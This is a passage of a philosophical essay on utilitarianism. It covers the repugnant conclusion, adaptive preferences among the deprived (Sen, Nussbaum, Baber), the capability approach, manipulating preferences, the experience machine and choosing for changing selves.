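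*Millian superiorities and the repugnant conclusion* (Jensen, 2008) shows that if value is additive and some number of excellent lives outweighs any number of drab ones, then a single excellent life does too. This holds even if we start from the philosopher James Griffin's suggestion, which would seem more reasonable, that a large number of excellent lives is required. In Nebel's illustration, ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, but a million drab lives are at least as good as one excellent life. Then two million drab lives are at least as good as two excellent ones, three million are at least as good as three, and so on until some number of drab lives is at least as good as ten billion excellent ones, which contradicts the first assumption.

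We could escape this argument by saying that each extra drab life adds less value than the one before. Nebel objects that the value of creating a happy person here would then depend on how many people live on distant planets. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, argues that we can't plausibly say the same about suffering, because the billionth person in agony matters as much as the first.

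Even ranking the totals may not avoid the repugnant conclusion. If important goods can come in tiny amounts, a huge population with a trace of them in each life could still rank above a smaller, flourishing one. Nebel replies that some of these goods may be all-or-nothing, such as having a meaningful life, and that others may require a combination of things like friendship, understanding and achievement, which nobody could have without living fairly well. On such views, higher goods come in steps, as h does in the formula.

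### Thresholds and imprecise comparisons

Davies, in *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures*, defends a milder hierarchy, close to Beaumont's reading of Mill. He accepts that we can trade bodily and mental pleasures for each other, but thinks no amount of bodily pleasure could make up for losing the capacity for mental pleasure. Like Hauskeller, he wouldn't give up all bodily pleasure for any amount of mental pleasure, so neither kind simply outranks the other. This view is much easier to believe than lexical priority, and it still gives the soul a reason to refuse the oyster's life. It doesn't settle whether one person's loss of such a capacity outweighs a small pleasure for each of a billion others.

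In his 2016 paper, Parfit answers the spectrum argument by saying that many comparisons are imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet the fairly successful writer is clearly worse off than the slightly more successful one. In the same way, we could imagine a series of populations, each larger than the one before but with a slightly lower quality of life. Each might be no worse than the one before, even though the final population would be much worse than the first.

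Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's proof about weak superiority doesn't apply here, because it assumes that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Without that assumption, they can still prove a weaker result. If no quantity of the last good in the sequence is better than a certain amount of the first, then for some good in the sequence, no quantity of the next good is better than a certain amount of it. Parfit accepts this, but he has to defend it against a harder argument.

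The argument starts with a world of ten billion people at level 100. In the first step, they all rise to 101, and a million times as many other people are added at level 95. This seems to be an improvement, and Parfit agrees. In the second step, everyone moves to 99. For each person who loses 2 units, a million people gain 4, and everyone is equal. If this is an improvement too, then the larger world at 99 is better than the original one at 100, and repeating the process leads down to muzak and potatoes. Parfit therefore denies that the levelling makes things better, and says the worlds before and after it are only imprecisely equally good. He admits that this is not plausible in itself, but thinks it is easier to believe than the repugnant conclusion.

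Nebel builds imprecision into his ranking with a threshold. Suppose an option's total of important goods must be more than 10 units higher than another's to outweigh any amount of trivial goods. If the difference is smaller, and the other option has more trivial goods, neither option is better. The government may now choose the toothache relief over a single evening of Haydn, but it may not give up 11 units of important goods for any amount of relief. With only one threshold, however, a gain of 9 important units doesn't outweigh the loss of even the smallest amount of trivial good. Nebel thinks this has no appeal, so he considers using several thresholds. He has also come to seriously doubt whether two things can be incommensurable in value.

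The threshold is hard to combine with maximising. Of any two scores, either one is higher or they are equal, so single scores can't represent a case where neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. The threshold also causes a problem when choices come one after another. Suppose a government starts with totals of (100, 0) and will trade 5 units of important goods for 1 unit of trivial ones whenever the new outcome is no worse than the current one. It moves to (95, 1), then (90, 2), then (85, 3). No trade made the outcome worse than the one just before it, but together they lost 15 important units, so by the same rule the government is worse off than when it began.

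## Can people's satisfaction be trusted when it has adapted to hardship?

Whichever ranking of pleasures a government adopts, it usually finds out how people are doing by asking how satisfied they are or looking at what they choose. Neither method works well if people who have had very little for a long time come to want very little. They may report that they are satisfied, and a government that adds up satisfaction will then see little reason to help them.

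### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the problem its usual name, adaptive preferences, in *Sour grapes* (1982). He calls preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting their aspirations to their possibilities. In the fable behind the title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. If all that matters is whether he gets what he wants, keeping him away from the grapes does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he expects to go without them, so Elster argues that his preferences can hardly justify leaving him without. Elster thinks adaptive preferences are a problem for every variety of utilitarianism, whether it maximises total or average utility.

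Many harmless changes of mind also depend on what a person can get. Someone who moves inland and takes up hill-walking may find that she likes it better than swimming. Because she has learned this by trying both, she will probably still prefer hill-walking if she moves back to the coast. The fox who called the grapes sour, by contrast, would change his mind as soon as he could reach them. Adaptation also differs from manipulation, in which a ruler, an advertiser or a machine shapes what people want. The fox deceives himself without anyone's help, although others, such as the vineyard's owner, may benefit.

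Adaptation is hardest to separate from what Elster calls character planning, in which people see that they can't have something and deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. Elster thinks character planning is compatible with autonomy and adaptation isn't, but Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that he never explains why. The fact that character planning is conscious can't alone explain the difference, because we form most of our preferences unconsciously, and nobody thinks that wanting to sleep at the end of the day threatens autonomy. Colburn argues instead that adaptation works only while the person is unaware of it. The fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he admits that he believes it because he can't reach them. But a hungry woman who cultivates a taste for cheap food, so that she can afford more of it, can keep doing so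 while knowing why.

The fable of the fox and the grapes is a bigger problem for preference theorists than for Bentham. The fox would enjoy the grapes whatever he now says about them, so a hedonist can count the pleasure he is missing. Hedonists have trouble when people's feelings adapt as well as their wants, or when measuring pleasure depends on what people report.

### Deprivation that people don't report

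Sen argued that adaptation is common among the very poor. People who see no hope of improvement learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wanting what they can't have, so measures of happiness and desire both understate how deprived they are. One of his examples was a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

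The philosopher Martha Nussbaum concludes in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her examples come from conversations with women in India. In Andhra Pradesh she met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but who had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to. They then began to demand clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Another woman, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln without complaining, although women there earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her.

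Suppose a fund can afford a new water supply for one of three villages of equal size. It asks the villagers to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and expects a new supply to raise any village's rating to 9.

| Village | Days of clean water a month | Satisfaction now | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 8 | 1 |

If the fund helps the least satisfied village, it will choose A. It will also choose A if it looks for the largest gain in satisfaction, because people in C are already close to 9. If a campaign then makes people in C angry about their water and their score falls to 3, their expected gain rises to 6 and C becomes the fund's first choice, though its water is as dirty as before. A careful utilitarian would also count the illnesses and early deaths that dirty water causes, which would help C, although people can get used to being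 ill too.

Nussbaum objects that anyone who measures development by satisfaction must regard such a campaign as harmful, since it makes people less satisfied. Quinn (2019), in *"The First Article to Look to is Power"*, replies on Bentham's behalf that this calculation is incomplete, because the dissatisfaction is likely to be temporary and the benefit permanent. If people in C lose 5 points for a year and then gain 1 point over their original score for 20 years, each of them ends up 15 points better off. So a utilitarian can support the campaign if it is likely to bring them clean water, but not if it only makes them angry.

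### How far do people get used to hardship?

Hedonic adaptation is psychologists' term for the return of happiness towards its earlier level. In the best-known study, from 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average, the controls at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. The winners also took less pleasure than the controls in everyday things such as eating breakfast.

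The accident victims in this study were clearly less happy than the controls, though people often cite it as evidence that we adapt to almost anything. The researchers also interviewed people only after the event, so they could not measure how anyone's happiness had changed. According to *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data*, some later psychologists took adaptation to be quick, complete and inevitable, until studies by Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and others led to a more cautious view.

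Panel studies, which question the same people year after year, give a better test of adaptation. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes Diener and colleagues, who report that people adapted completely to marriage but had not fully adapted to unemployment or severe disability even after many years. Researchers still disagree about some events, including marriage. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* cites evidence that marriage, like unemployment, has lasting effects.

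Later research has also cast doubt on the lottery result. Using German panel data, Oswald and Winkelmann found in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction* that winning makes people more satisfied with their income. The most precise evidence is in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, where Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) analysed 3,362 survey responses from Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared only players whose prizes differed by chance, and the invitation letter didn't mention lotteries.

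Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would add about 0.7 points, which is too small to detect reliably with Brickman's 22 winners. The effect was no weaker for people who had won longer ago, but the survey can't show how far winners had adjusted in the first five years. The estimated effect on happiness was less than half as large as the effect on life satisfaction and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bentham would care more about the happiness result, because he wanted to add up feelings.

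Evidence about poverty bears more directly on Sen's argument than evidence about lottery prizes. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used data on almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. They found that life satisfaction falls when people are poor, falls further the poorer they are, and shows little sign of recovering while they stay poor.

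So satisfaction surveys do detect a good deal of hardship. National averages reflect it too, since people in Afghanistan place themselves far lower on the ladder of possible lives than people in Finland do. Sen would be wrong to say that the poor generally report being content, but he can still argue that people may not rate their lives lower for lacking something that neither they nor their neighbours have ever had, such as clean water. Many of the Germans, by contrast, had known better times and lived among people who were better off. A panel study can't easily test Sen's narrower claim, because people who have never had clean water have no earlier period with it to compare with the present.

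### What the women would have chosen

Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that the women in Nussbaum's examples never preferred their deprivation. She thinks critics have confused preferences with cravings. In her sense, to prefer one thing to another is to be disposed to choose it after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. Baber has dieted so long that she no longer craves bread and cheese, but she would go back to them at once if they didn't make her gain weight, so she still prefers them to tofu.

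On this account, the fox has the same ranking all along:

1. Grapes and no frustration
2. No grapes and no frustration
3. No grapes and frustration

The fox gets rid of his frustration by persuading himself that the grapes are sour, which is the best he can do while they are out of reach, but he would still be better off with the grapes. Jayamma didn't waste energy on anger because she had good reason to think that nothing would change, but Baber is confident that she would have gladly taken a better job. Vasanti believed that she had to choose between her husband and homelessness. She left him when she learned that her family would take her back. Preference theorists can therefore say that both women were badly off and needed better options.

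Baber contrasts them with the hostages in the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, who became attached to their captors and rejected help from officials, so their preferences really had changed. But this comparison doesn't refute Elster, since he too would expect the fox to jump for the grapes once he could reach them. Elster says the fox's preference changed twice, while Baber says it never changed.

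The two readings are just as hard to separate in the surveys Baber discusses. In Nigeria, the share of women who said that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013, and in Benin it fell from 39% to 10% over a similar period. Baber suggests that many women had only been reporting the local rules, and that education and wealth made them aware of other ways to live. But we would expect the same fall if the women's preferences had adapted to those rules.

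Baber's reply works well as a defence of preference theory, but it doesn't help the water fund. In her ranking, the fox feels no frustration either when he has the grapes or when he has given up on them, so asking whether he is frustrated won't tell us which situation he is in. We can't infer his preference from his choices either, because nobody has offered him grapes. The fund would have to make people in village C a believable offer, such as a choice between the water supply and its cost in cash. (Baber favours money and public services over consciousness-raising, which she finds patronising.) Even then, the fund would learn what people in C prefer but not whether they would gain more than people in A. Baber accepts that preference theory needs a further principle to decide who should get scarce resources.

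Serene Khader, one of the critics Baber answers, objects that if development aims at satisfying preferences, we must satisfy even those that bad circumstances have deformed. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader treats an adapted preference as suspect only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and is one that the person might give up after reflection and in better conditions. Baber and Khader therefore both look to what people would want if things were better. They disagree more sharply about a woman who knows all the alternatives and still prefers to live under rules that subordinate her. Baber accepts that there may be such women, and on her theory they are better off living as they prefer. Khader can ask whether such a life allows a woman to flourish.

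### When adapting is sensible

Dale Dorsey argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017) that a preference isn't faulty just because it has adapted. If satisfying a preference does someone no good, there must be another reason, which could equally apply to a preference that hadn't adapted.

Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, gives an example that supports this. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. She is now free of them and loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her. Breakey draws on a test from the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who thinks an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. Amy would pass this test, but the fox presumably wouldn't, once he noticed that he had no evidence about how the grapes taste.

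Breakey also thinks that critics have grouped together several quite different changes. Suppose that a woman wants to be a doctor and can't be:

| Change | What she comes to think or feel |
|---|---|
| Moral disapproval | "I want it, but it is wrong of me." |
| Resignation | "I want it, but what I want doesn't matter." |
| Hellenistic adaptation | "Wanting it made me unhappy, and I no longer do." |
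| Sour grapes | "Medicine is a bad career for anyone." |
| Habitual dislike | She dwells on its faults until the thought of it disgusts her. |

Breakey defends only Hellenistic adaptation, which he names after the Stoics and Epicureans. They held that wanting what we can't get brings disappointment, fear and conflict with our other aims. The Stoic Epictetus, who had been a slave, added that whoever controls the things we want is our master, so giving up such wants can make us freer. Breakey doesn't require the change to be deliberate. It's enough that the person is dissatisfied, sees no prospect of success and loses the desire as a result. The Stoic case also raises the harder question of whether changing people's preferences on purpose is a gain, although the Stoics were changing their own.

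Breakey thinks Sen's and Nussbaum's examples are mostly cases of resignation. Vasanti thought abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She hadn't come to prefer it. A utilitarian can count her wish to escape while rejecting her belief that the wish doesn't matter, because everyone's preferences count. This answer is good if someone learns of the wish, but a woman who thinks her wishes are irrelevant may not mention them to an interviewer.

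Breakey does accept one limit on the use of adapted preferences. They are good reasons for other people to respect what someone agrees to or refuses in her own life, but poor reasons for deciding what opportunities to provide. A woman may have been sensible to stop wanting a medical career when no college would admit her. Her contentment is no reason for the college to keep excluding women, nor is it evidence of what her daughter should want. Similarly, people in village C may be wise not to spend their days longing for clean water, but the fund still shouldn't treat their peace of mind as a reason to build the supply elsewhere.

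### Measuring what people can do

Sen proposes looking instead at what people are able to do and be. He uses the term "functionings" for the things a person actually manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in village life. A person's capability is the range of combinations of functionings that he or she could choose. A monk who fasts and a man who can't afford food may be equally hungry, but the monk could eat and so has the greater capability. The capability approach also differs from comparing incomes, because someone who uses a wheelchair may need a larger income than her neighbour to get around equally well.

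If the fund measured access to clean water, it would put C first however satisfied people there said they were. But somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. Nussbaum has a list of central ones, and she acknowledges that many women have not wanted some of the things on it for themselves. She responds to the charge of paternalism by arguing that governments should aim at capability and leave people to choose whether to use it. If the fund builds a tap, for example, villagers are free not to use it. This answers much of the charge, though the fund can't spend the same money on something the villagers would rather have. Baber adds that the list provides no way to make such trade-offs. For example, it includes living to the end of a life of normal length, but we can't work out from it how much rich countries should spend on helping people reach 85 when people elsewhere die much younger.

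Quinn argues that Bentham anticipated much of this approach. Bentham thought that voluntary action requires knowledge and power as well as inclination. A poor man who wants to save for his old age but has no safe place to keep his money might as well spend it at the pub. Bentham wrote that when people seem to lack inclination, and perhaps really do, the reason is often that they lack opportunity. He also listed 32 circumstances, including health, wealth and climate, that affect how much pleasure or pain people get from the same cause. He wanted legislators to pursue happiness mainly by providing security and subsistence, which they can do without asking how satisfied each person is.

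Bentham noticed adaptation too, but he sometimes drew conclusions that Sen would reject. He proposed making workhouse life easier for people who had once been prosperous, because they were used to comfort. This makes sense if we count only suffering, and the proposal favours them for the same reason that the fund favoured village A. He also thought that the poor were spared much pain because they didn't compare themselves with the rich. On slavery, he called it absurd to try to show by arithmetic that people who feel miserable should be happy. That is a good reply to a slave-owner, but by the same reasoning we couldn't prove that a contented slave was miserable.

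Adaptation is also a problem for the capability approach. If the fund can provide either clean water or a school, it has to decide how much weight to give each. Sen leaves such weights to public discussion, in which people should consider how things look from outside their own society. Quinn notes that the weights will therefore depend partly on the local culture, and repeats the philosopher L. W. Sumner's warning that judgements about which capabilities matter may themselves have adapted. A village where no girl has ever gone to school might still rank the school last after a free and open discussion.

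## Is it a gain to make people want what they already have?

The villagers got used to dirty water without anyone planning it. A government that noticed how little this cost might decide to encourage it by persuading people to want less. If it succeeded, people would be more satisfied, and it isn't obvious how a utilitarian could object.

Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, we can give her an apple or get her to prefer bananas. Preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy preferences as much as possible overall, usually have the first way in mind, but nothing in their theory favours it over the second.

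### The cheaper way to satisfy a worker

Suppose a worker's satisfaction is the quality of his job minus the quality he aspires to. His job scores 3 and he aspires to 8, so his satisfaction is −5. His employer can spend 10 to raise the job to 8, or spend 1 to persuade him to lower his aspiration to 3.

| | Cost | Final satisfaction | By an aspiration of 8 | By an aspiration of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
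| Do nothing | 0 | 3 − 8 = −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Improve the job | 10 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Lower the aspiration | 1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | −5 | 0 |

Both methods raise the worker's satisfaction to 0, so an employer who cares only about final satisfaction will choose persuasion because it is cheaper. With 10 to spend, he could improve one job and add 5 to the total, or persuade ten workers and add 50. At the same price per point, lowering a worker's aspiration to zero instead of 3 would cost 1.6 and produce a satisfaction of 3, which is more than the good job would produce.

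The persuasion has improved nothing by either the worker's old aspiration or his new one, since someone who aspires to 3 would have scored the job at 0 all along. We find a gain only because we use his old aspiration to score the job before the persuasion and his new one to score it afterwards. But if the numbers represent felt frustration, he does feel better, and a hedonist has to count that.

### When changing the preference seems right

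Zinke thinks it is sometimes right to change what people want. She imagines a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. In another example, a couple can afford only one honeymoon and insist on taking it together, but he wants the sea and she wants the mountains. Both can get what they want only if one of them changes their mind.

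But she also describes a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates strong new ones for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone connected to the machine passionately wants it to be even. If only the amount of satisfaction counts, we ought to connect everybody. Most people would strongly prefer that nobody tampered with their preferences, but the machine can remove that preference before it changes the others.

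Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences where we can, and change them only where we can't. The rule gives sensible results for the singer and the machine. It also requires the employer to improve the job, provided that "can't" doesn't include "can't afford to". Otherwise an employer with only 5 to spend could start persuading at once. Zinke doubts that preference utilitarians have any grounds for the rule. It appeals to us because we value autonomy, or shaping our own preferences, and these have no natural place in a theory on which only satisfaction has value.

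### Helvétius and *Brave New World*

Claude-Adrien Helvétius (1715–1771), a French philosopher who influenced Bentham, thought education and law could shape people into almost anything. Isaiah Berlin counted him among six enemies of human liberty in *Freedom and Its Betrayal* (2002). As Berlin read him, enlightened men would use "sticks and carrots for the human donkey" until people acquired better habits without noticing. Berlin thought this would replace the tyranny of ignorance with a tyranny of reason, and leave no room for "choice for the sake of choice".

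Thomson, in *Helvétius, Enemy or Friend of Freedom?*, finds much of this unfair. According to Berlin, Helvétius says he doesn't care if men are vicious, but the French means only that it matters little, because good laws can make up for it. Helvétius also held that legitimate government rests on election. Rewards and punishments don't necessarily change what people want. A thief who stops stealing for fear of prison may still want the money.

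Even so, Thomson shares Berlin's worry about secrecy, because Helvétius wrote of finding ways to make a people pass "insensibly" from misery to happiness. One passage Thomson cites is weaker evidence than it looks. It says that a state should equalise wealth by gradual and insensible steps, but people who slowly become less poor are better off by their old standards as well as their new ones.

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state decides before people are born what work they will do, then makes sure they will like it. Nurses give electric shocks to babies who reach for books and flowers, so that the babies won't grow up to be factory workers who waste time on either. A drug called soma relieves any unhappiness that remains. Mustapha Mond, one of the state's ten Controllers, boasts that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

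Huxley's workers are a harder case than the man who aspired to 8. The state begins conditioning them as embryos, so they have few earlier preferences for it to override, and Zinke's rule hardly protects them. To object on their behalf, we have to compare their lives with the lives they could have had, and they would not see the point of the comparison. Mond says the state has thousands of plans for labour-saving machinery but doesn't use them, because the workers wouldn't know what to do with more leisure. So conditioning can also remove the case for improving people's circumstances later.

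### The experience machine

The employer could also leave the job and the aspiration alone and make the worker believe that the job is better than it is. The experience machine is the extreme case, since people inside it believe that everything they experience is real. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks us to imagine floating in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate our brains, so that we seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. We choose the experiences in advance, and everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs us to stay out.

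Nozick thought we wouldn't plug into the experience machine because we want to do things and not only experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. If he is right, something matters to us besides how life feels from the inside, which counts against hedonism.

Nozick's tank is not a problem for preference theorists, since people in it don't get the real achievements they want. But *The Desire Machine* describes a counterpart designed for these theorists, in which minor brain surgery makes people want everything that actually happens. These people have no false beliefs and all their desires are satisfied, so neither hedonists nor preference theorists can easily explain why anyone should refuse the operation. After it, people become lethargic, since they no longer want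 to change anything, including injustice. A surgeon could also combine the two machines by removing someone's wish for real achievements and then putting her in the tank. Nozick had an answer to this in a later discussion, from 1989, where he said that a connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) asked 79 first-year students about Nozick's version of the experience machine, and 66 preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a fear that it would malfunction.

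In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he said that their real lives were in a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 wanted to leave. The encyclopedia reports this as 13% without mentioning the prison, which makes the result look like stronger evidence against Nozick than it is. When De Brigard said nothing about their real lives, or said they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, about half wanted to leave. The groups were small, but half is still far fewer than Nozick would lead us to expect. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) suggests two explanations, status quo bias, which is an irrational preference for things as they are, and risk aversion.

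Weijers tried to reduce this bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. He concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports a later survey of 140 Americans, in which 42% thought accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for themselves. The figure was 68% in a second group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had accepted places in their own machines.

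This last result often helps hedonists less than it seems to. In both versions, the machine provides improved copies of everyone's friends, so people who refuse in order to stay with their real friends want something besides pleasant experience. The surveys do show that Nozick overestimated how many people would refuse, and that some people who refuse do so for bad reasons.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive. The share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The pill is closer to the employer's persuasion, since the worker still sees his job accurately. Perhaps half of us would take such a pill, but Hindriks and Douven did not ask whether an employer could give it to workers secretly.

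### Whose preferences should judge the change?

Voorhoeve gives a more ordinary example in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. Paul is a struggling artist. On a scale from 0 (the worst life he can imagine) to 1 (the best), he rates his present life 0.8 and the life of a successful banker with a banker's tastes only 0.3, because he thinks a life without art is a poor one. But if he went to business school, he would acquire those tastes and then rate the banker's life 1. Nobody is coercing or brainwashing him. Would he be better off as a banker?

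If we judge by Paul's present preferences, the answer is no. But then, even after he had spent years as a contented banker, we would have to keep calling him badly off, judging him by values he no longer holds. *The Desire Machine* points out that this approach implies that growing up is a mistake. A child who wants to be an astronaut is less likely to become one if she stops wanting to, so by her present desires she should avoid any education that might change her mind.

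If we go by Paul's later preferences, he should go to business school, since 1 is more than 0.8. But by the same reasoning the employer should persuade the worker, and we should all connect to the preference adjustment machine. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, finds this problem in a test for "nudges", which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Suppose a government nudges a man who wants to stay childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad he was nudged, so the nudge passes the test, even though it succeeded by changing what he values.

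Pettigrew also describes Deborah, who has a virus that will be gone in three months. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. She would love that child and wouldn't exchange it for any other, but it would be absurd to treat her future gladness as a reason not to wait. In other cases, later preferences are not a stable guide to choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines Cheragh, whose literary standards will rise if she writes her novel. She will then think it wasn't worth writing, but she will wish she had written it if she doesn't.

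We could require that a person approve of a change in their preferences both before and after it happens. This works well for another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, who is very serious and would like to value frivolity a little more. He can spend more time with a light-hearted friend, and he will be happy with the change at every stage. But the rule also lets a seven-year-old who hates school veto lessons she will later be glad of, and it rules out both of Cheragh's options, since she will regret whichever she takes.

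A more neutral method is to add up all of a person's preferences, whenever he has them, according to their strength. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, shows what is wrong with this. He imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you could satisfy at once from the ample supplies he gives you. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 10, and your regret at being an addict has a strength of 1 a day. This method then implies that the drug improves your life by 9 a day, which is hard to believe.

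We can't solve this by ignoring desires that people would rather not have. As Parfit notes, someone in great pain would rather not have the desire for the pain to stop, but that desire obviously counts. He suggests counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of it. If you are injected with an addictive drug, you would prefer not to be an addict, both before and after the injection, so on this view the drug makes your life worse.

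This is a good answer to the drug case as Parfit describes it. But suppose the drug also makes people glad to be addicts. Their global preferences before and after the injection would then conflict, as Paul's do. Parfit advises someone who would be glad of whichever option he chose to pick the one he would be gladder of. That is reasonable for a choice between reading *King Lear* and going to a party, but it would favour any drug that made people glad enough to be addicts.

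### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves with different values. Pettigrew holds that we should decide by our present beliefs and a weighted average of the utilities of our past, present and future selves. In Paul's case we can ignore his past and give his present values a weight of w. If he remains an artist his values don't change, so that life is worth 0.8. The banker's life is worth

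0.3w + 1(1 − w) = 1 − 0.7w

This is more than 0.8 only if w is less than 2/7, or about 0.29. If present and future count equally, the banker's life is worth 0.65 and Paul should stay an artist.

This seems right for people choosing for themselves, since neither the present self nor the future one can decide alone. But it requires a common unit for comparing the two selves, so Jevons's problem about comparing minds also arises within a single life. Voorhoeve also objects to averages that depend on how long someone holds each set of values. If Paul is an artist for 30 years and then a banker for 10, such an average could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would improve his life as a banker, even though he now sees no value in them.

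The method is much less safe when an employer uses it. If every year counts equally, a man persuaded at 20 to lower his aspirations has perhaps one year of high aspirations to weigh against 45 years of low ones, so the persuasion scores better the earlier it starts.

### Informed, autonomous and fitting preferences

Preference theorists usually require preferences to be informed and rational, so they can discount the worker's new aspiration if he adopted it because his employer lied about other jobs.

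But the employer need not lie. If the persuasion works by repetition or surgery, the worker may know all the facts, reason well, and still aspire only to 3. Voorhoeve assumes that Paul's preferences are fully informed and rational throughout, and the conflict remains. Parfit borrows an example from Rawls of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, although he knows he could do important mathematics. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that if we said no rational person would want this, we would be relying on a prior view about which lives are better instead of on preferences.

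Another approach is to look at how the preference arose. Voorhoeve accepts that coercion, oppression or interference with a person's ability to think may discredit that person's later view of their own welfare. L. W. Sumner sets a similar condition in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He holds that people are well off if they are satisfied with their lives, know the relevant facts, and judge by values that are their own rather than the product of indoctrination or similar methods.

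This is the most convincing explanation of what the employer does wrong. It gives us a reason not to accept the worker's final score of 0, but no way to work out what number should replace it. We can't assume that his old score of −5 was more genuine, since an advertiser or an ambitious father may have given him the aspiration of 8. Huxley's workers have no earlier values to restore. A preference formed in a bad way can also still count. Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis, but stopping her from playing now would still harm her.

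*The Desire Machine* proposes judging desires by their objects. On this view, it is fitting to desire something if it is desirable, just as it is fitting to fear something if it is dangerous, and satisfying a desire benefits a person more the more fitting the desire is. Someone who comes to want all the world's injustice therefore gains little from getting it. What is fitting can differ between individuals, as dog food is desirable for a dog. The proposal handles the machines well, but it gives up the idea that people's own preferences settle what is good for them. Anyone who uses it to run a factory or a country, including a ruler like Mond, also has to decide which desires are fitting.

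### Why education is different

Nobody can avoid shaping other people's preferences. Children aren't born with views about poetry or careers, and parents and schools influence the ones they form. Mill wanted this influence to be very strong, since he hoped education would tie each person's happiness to the good of everyone. So a utilitarian of his kind can't object to changing preferences as such.

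How satisfied people end up is a poor guide to whether a change was good. Suppose a worker whose job scores 3 has never aspired to anything better, and evening classes raise his aspiration to 8. His satisfaction, which is the job's score minus his aspiration, falls from 0 to −5. Unless the classes lead to a better job or some other benefit, an employer who maximises satisfaction should close them. Mill can reply that the classes gave the worker access to pleasures he didn't know about, and that he can still enjoy the old ones. Similarly, a girl who learns to love poetry can still play push-pin, whereas Huxley's babies lose books and flowers and gain only a willingness to do without them.

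Mill had been through a programme of this kind himself. His father brought him up to find his happiness in the improvement of mankind. His *Autobiography* (1873) describes how, at 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once, and realised that he would not. He decided that his teachers had relied too much on praise and blame, which attach pleasure to things artificially, and that his habit of analysis had dissolved these attachments. He accordingly argued in *Utilitarianism* that wholly artificial moral feelings give way when people examine them, but that utilitarian ones can last because they rest on a natural desire for unity with other people.

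This suggests asking whether a person would keep a preference if he understood how he came to have it. The worker might stop being content if he learned that his contentment saved his employer 9, whereas people usually still like poetry after learning that a teacher set out to make them like it. But the question is useful only if people can still object to how their preferences were formed, and a sufficiently thorough employer would remove that ability too.

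## Is utility too vague a standard to rule out harm?

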